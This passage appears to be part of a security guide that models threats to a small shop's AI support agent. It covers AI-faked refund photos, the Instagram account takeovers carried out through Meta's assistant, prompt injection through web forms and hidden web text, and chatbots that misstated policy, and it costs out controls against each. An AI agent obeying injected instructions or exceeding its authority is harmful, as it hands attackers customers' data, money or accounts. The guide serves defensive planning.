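*Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 29 people about how the fraud is done. Seventeen had worked for merchants and 13 for shopping platforms, including one who had worked for both. They described mould added to pictures of fruit and cracks added to pictures of shoes. One merchant found that somebody had used the same altered photo to claim compensation from four shops at once. A platform worker said that refunds of up to 20 yuan (about $3) with no return were mostly approved directly and written off as an internal loss. Another merchant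 said that a customer loses nothing by trying, because they still have the goods if the shop spots the fake.

Interviews like these show how the fraud works but not how common it is, and merchants can only describe the fakes they noticed. The same problem affects what interviewees said about defences. One platform worker said customers asked for more pictures and videos usually can't fabricate them, but anyone who did would have looked like an honest customer. Financial Express' *When customers are deceivers* reports that fraudsters already show fake damage from several angles.

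Some shops have stopped suspicious claims by asking for more evidence. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* describes a customer who sent the bedding company Boll & Branch photos of torn sheets, one of which carried an AI watermark. Staff asked to see the damage on a video call and never heard back. Media Drum World's *Shops face AI-faked photos of ‘broken’ goods in refund claims* (2026) reports a similar case at a custom mug maker, whose founder said the fragments in a photo "didn't even add up to make a mug". That customer also stopped replying when the firm asked for more pictures. An honest customer might also give up over a mug, so the silence doesn't prove fraud, and the firm says only that it suspects a fake.

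Most of the large loss figures come from Forter, a company that sells fraud prevention. Home of Direct Commerce's *80 per cent of retail fraud uses AI and returns abuse rising* reports that Forter stopped an $800,000 ring that bought cheap items and claimed instant refunds with altered photos. In TechRadar's *AI image tools*, Forter's marketing chief describes a $1.5 million operation over Christmas 2025. Media Drum World mentions a Forter case worth more than $1 million. Some of these may be the same case, so adding the figures together could count the same losses twice.

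Broader figures are even harder to use. The insurer Admiral recorded 71% more fraud in 2025 than in 2024, according to Financial Express, but only partly blames AI. Modern Retail reports an industry estimate that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent, but that estimate includes every kind of dishonest return.

A survey cited by Media Drum World found that one in 40 UK consumers admitted making a false refund claim. The team can't use that figure to estimate the shop's yearly false claims, because the survey didn't measure claims against one shop in one year. If the shop has 100,000 customers, the figure would suggest 2,500 false claims, more than the 1,500 damage claims it gets in a year.

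The shop would learn more by choosing 100 damage claims at random and asking for the goods back. If 20 turn out to be false, the best estimate is 300 false claims a year, although with such a small sample the true number could be from about 200 to 430.

### What has gone wrong with other support agents

Attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts between about 17 April and early June 2026. They asked the assistant to send a verification code to their own email address, and it did. Meta notified at least 20,225 people (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*). The motive was partly money, as attackers resold short usernames on Telegram, and two of the stolen names were reportedly worth more than $1 million together (The Decoder, *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*).

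The Decoder calls this a form of prompt injection. Meta says the assistant worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant the system didn't check whether the new address belonged to the account. Either way, the remedy is a check in ordinary software that no customer can talk their way past. For the shop, that means comparing every refund with the order. A $150 refund won't attract people who can sell a username for six figures, but asking for one takes just as little skill.

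Researchers have also attacked business agents through public web forms. The OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce* (2026) describes flaws that Capsule Security found in the two companies' agent platforms. Both companies have since patched them. The OECD's monitor treats the flaws as exploited in practice, but a security company found them, so the team should count this case as a demonstration unless a victim comes forward.

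Support agents can also cost a company money without an attacker. IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline refused to pay, and in 2024 a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's statement. The ruling binds only the two parties, but Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation*, a legal analysis, warns that a company may be held responsible for a wrong statement even if its chatbot had no authority to make promises.

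A customer-support agent can make a shop's small mistake much worse. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the retailer Who Gives A Crap sent an email with a typo that appeared to halve the number of toilet rolls in a subscription. When a customer asked about it, the agent confirmed the wrong number and apologised for the unclear wording. The company shut the agent down.

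### Which controls pay for themselves

The team applies the expected-loss formula to each threat and its control.

| Threat | Expected yearly loss | Control | Yearly cost | Loss removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked photos | 300 × 60% × $60 = $10,800 | Ask for the item back in doubtful cases | $2,000 | 75% | $6,100 |
| Compromised package | 2% × $500,000 = $10,000 | Pinned versions and narrow credentials | $3,000 | 80% | $5,000 |
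| Stolen key | 4% × $100,000 = $4,000 | Keys that expire daily and a daily limit on refunds | $1,000 | 80% | $2,200 |
| Injected refunds | 400 × 5% × $150 = $3,000 | Refund cap with an order check | $1,000 | 90% | $1,700 |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | 40,000 × 0.25% × $40 = $4,000 | Pass unusual cases to a person | $2,000 | 70% | $800 |
| Membership inference | 0.05% × $200,000 = $100 | Private training | $40,000 | 90% | −$39,910 |

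Private training (here, differential privacy) would break even only if the yearly chance of a successful attack were $40,000 ÷ (0.9 × $200,000), or about 22%. The team's guess is 0.05%. Removing names from the old conversations before fine-tuning would be much cheaper, and would also help if the model repeated parts of those conversations.

The $2,000 for faked photos covers 250 checks at $8 each, but not the annoyance to honest customers. Without the control, 180 fakes a year would succeed. The control stops 135 of them, so at most 115 of the 250 customers checked would be honest. The control still saves money unless the company loses more than about $53 in future profit from each of those honest customers.

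Asking for the item back also gives the shop better evidence than a suspicious photo. In Britain, a seller generally has to repair or replace an item that proves faulty within six months, unless the seller can show that it wasn't faulty when sold. A marketing lecturer quoted by Media Drum World warns that software for detecting fake images can be wrong. The agent should therefore never reject a claim because of a detector's score alone.

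Some of the controls overlap. Suppose half of the $4,000 lost when the agent exceeds its instructions comes from excessive refunds and half from mistaken promises. The order check would stop the excessive refunds at no extra cost, which raises its net gain from $1,700 to $3,700. Passing unusual cases to a person would then save only 70% of the remaining $2,000, or $1,400, and would still cost $2,000. The team drops that control and instead has the agent paste the exact wording of the refund policy into its replies.

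Narrow credentials also limit what a thief can do with a stolen key. Even if they halve the loss from a theft, the expiring keys still save $600 more than they cost. The four controls the team keeps cost $7,000 a year, less than a fifth of the price of private training.

### Multiplying the guesses by ten

The shop can measure some of its likelihoods by checking samples of claims and replies. It has much less evidence for a poisoned package, a stolen key or membership inference. The 5% success rate for injected instructions is also uncertain, since published rates vary widely. The team multiplies these four likelihoods by ten and leaves the others unchanged. The table leaves out the overlaps to keep the comparison simple.

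| Control | Original net gain | Original rank | New net gain | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions and narrow credentials | $5,000 | 2 | $77,000 | 1 |
| Expiring keys and a daily limit | $2,200 | 3 | $31,000 | 2 |
| Refund cap with an order check | $1,700 | 4 | $26,000 | 3 |
| Ask for the item back | $6,100 | 1 | $6,100 | 4 |
| Pass unusual cases to a person | $800 | 5 | $800 | 5 |
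| Private training | −$39,910 | 6 | −$39,100 | 6 |

The photo check falls from first place to fourth, although its value is unchanged. Private training stays last, and would be worth its cost only if the team's guess were more than 400 times too low.

The guesses could also be ten times too high. If so, the controls against packages, keys and injected refunds would each cost more than it saved, counting only the threat it was bought for. Pinned versions and narrow credentials, for example, would cost $3,000 and save $800. Whether to buy these three controls at all matters more than the order of purchase, so the team looks for better evidence on each.

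Prompt injection is the easiest threat to assess. Before launch, testers can send the agent a few hundred disguised instructions and count the refunds it issues, as long as they reword the attempts that fail.

For packages, the break-even probability is 0.75% a year. Attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice in 2026, so a shop that depends on dozens of packages can reasonably expect a higher risk. A $500,000 loss might also put the shop out of business, which would justify the control even if it cost slightly more than it saved on average.

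The evidence on keys is of limited help. *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (Mills, 2026) cites an IBM finding that 92% of AI-related breaches involved organisations without basic access controls. If nearly all organisations lack those controls, the figure is little help in judging whether the controls work. But the break-even probability is only 1.25% a year, and the daily limit would also reduce losses from a software bug that paid refunds twice, so the team buys this control too.

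### Letting the agent browse the web and email suppliers

The sales manager then wants the agent to also track parcels on couriers' websites and email suppliers to order replacements for broken goods.

The team adds two arrows to the map and leaves most of the threat model unchanged. Attacks using faked photos and membership inference work as before. The browsing software adds new packages, which the shop can pin like the others, and the supplier mailbox needs its own login with narrow permissions.

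The new features make injected instructions more dangerous. The agent could previously write only to the customer who had written to it, but now hidden text could make it send customers' addresses to a stranger posing as a supplier. The order check wouldn't detect this, because it covers only refunds.

The agent is unlikely to come across such text by chance. At the rate Khodayari and colleagues found in their web archive, an agent that opened 50,000 random pages a year would meet an injection every two or three years. But an attacker can write a page and, as a customer, email a link to it with the message "photos of the damage are here", and the agent will open the page.

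The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions financial losses, but the Zscaler findings it summarises include no confirmed victim. The team should therefore record an attempt and list the harm as unknown.

Unit 42 describes a hypothetical attack in which a shopping agent looks for discounts on a malicious site, where hidden text makes it add a $100 gift card for the attacker to the order. A similar trick could make the shop's agent have a supplier deliver goods to a stranger. Even without an attacker, the shop's agent could order 500 mugs instead of five.

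| New threat | Expected yearly loss | Control | Yearly cost | Loss removed | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sends customers' data to a stranger | 2% × $250,000 = $5,000 | Software allows only listed websites and supplier addresses | $1,000 | 90% | $3,500 |
| Agent places a wrong order | 5 × $1,000 = $5,000 | A person approves every order | $1,500 | 90% | $3,000 |

Approval is a good choice here because the agent will place only about three orders a week, few enough for a person to read each request properly. The list of websites also stops the agent from opening customers' links, so customers will have to attach their photos. The testers repeat their injection tests before launch because the 5% success rate came from testing an agent that read only email.

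### The one-page record

The team keeps its conclusions on one page and leaves the calculations in a separate file.

The support agent reads email and photos, issues refunds, visits listed websites and writes to listed suppliers. The head of customer service owns it and can switch it off and cancel its keys. The largest loss considered is $500,000, from a compromised package. The evidence was last checked on 5 December 2026.

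| Threat | Evidence | Decision | Next review | Review sooner if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faked damage photos | Realised, with many reports but few proven cases | Ask for the item back in doubtful cases | March 2027 | More than 30% of a sample of claims are false |
| Compromised package | Realised, LiteLLM twice in 2026 | Pin versions and narrow the credentials | March 2027 | Any package we use reports a compromise |
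| Data sent to a stranger | Attempts on the web, harm unknown | Allow only listed sites and addresses | February 2027 | The software blocks an attempt, or someone extends the list |
| Wrong order to a supplier | No known case, described by Unit 42 | A person approves every order | June 2027 | Orders exceed ten a day |
| Stolen key | Realised, LiteLLM and METR in 2026 | Daily keys and a daily refund limit | March 2027 | Someone with access leaves, or refunds reach the limit |
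| Injected refunds | Realised, closest case is Instagram in 2026 | Refund cap with an order check | February 2027 | The vendor changes the model, or we rewrite its instructions |
| Agent exceeds its instructions | Real losses without an attacker, such as Air Canada | Order check, and exact policy wording in replies | Monthly sample of 100 replies | The refund policy changes |
| Membership inference | Feasible | Accept the risk, and remove names before fine-tuning | December 2027 | Someone uses it against a working product, or we start selling health goods |
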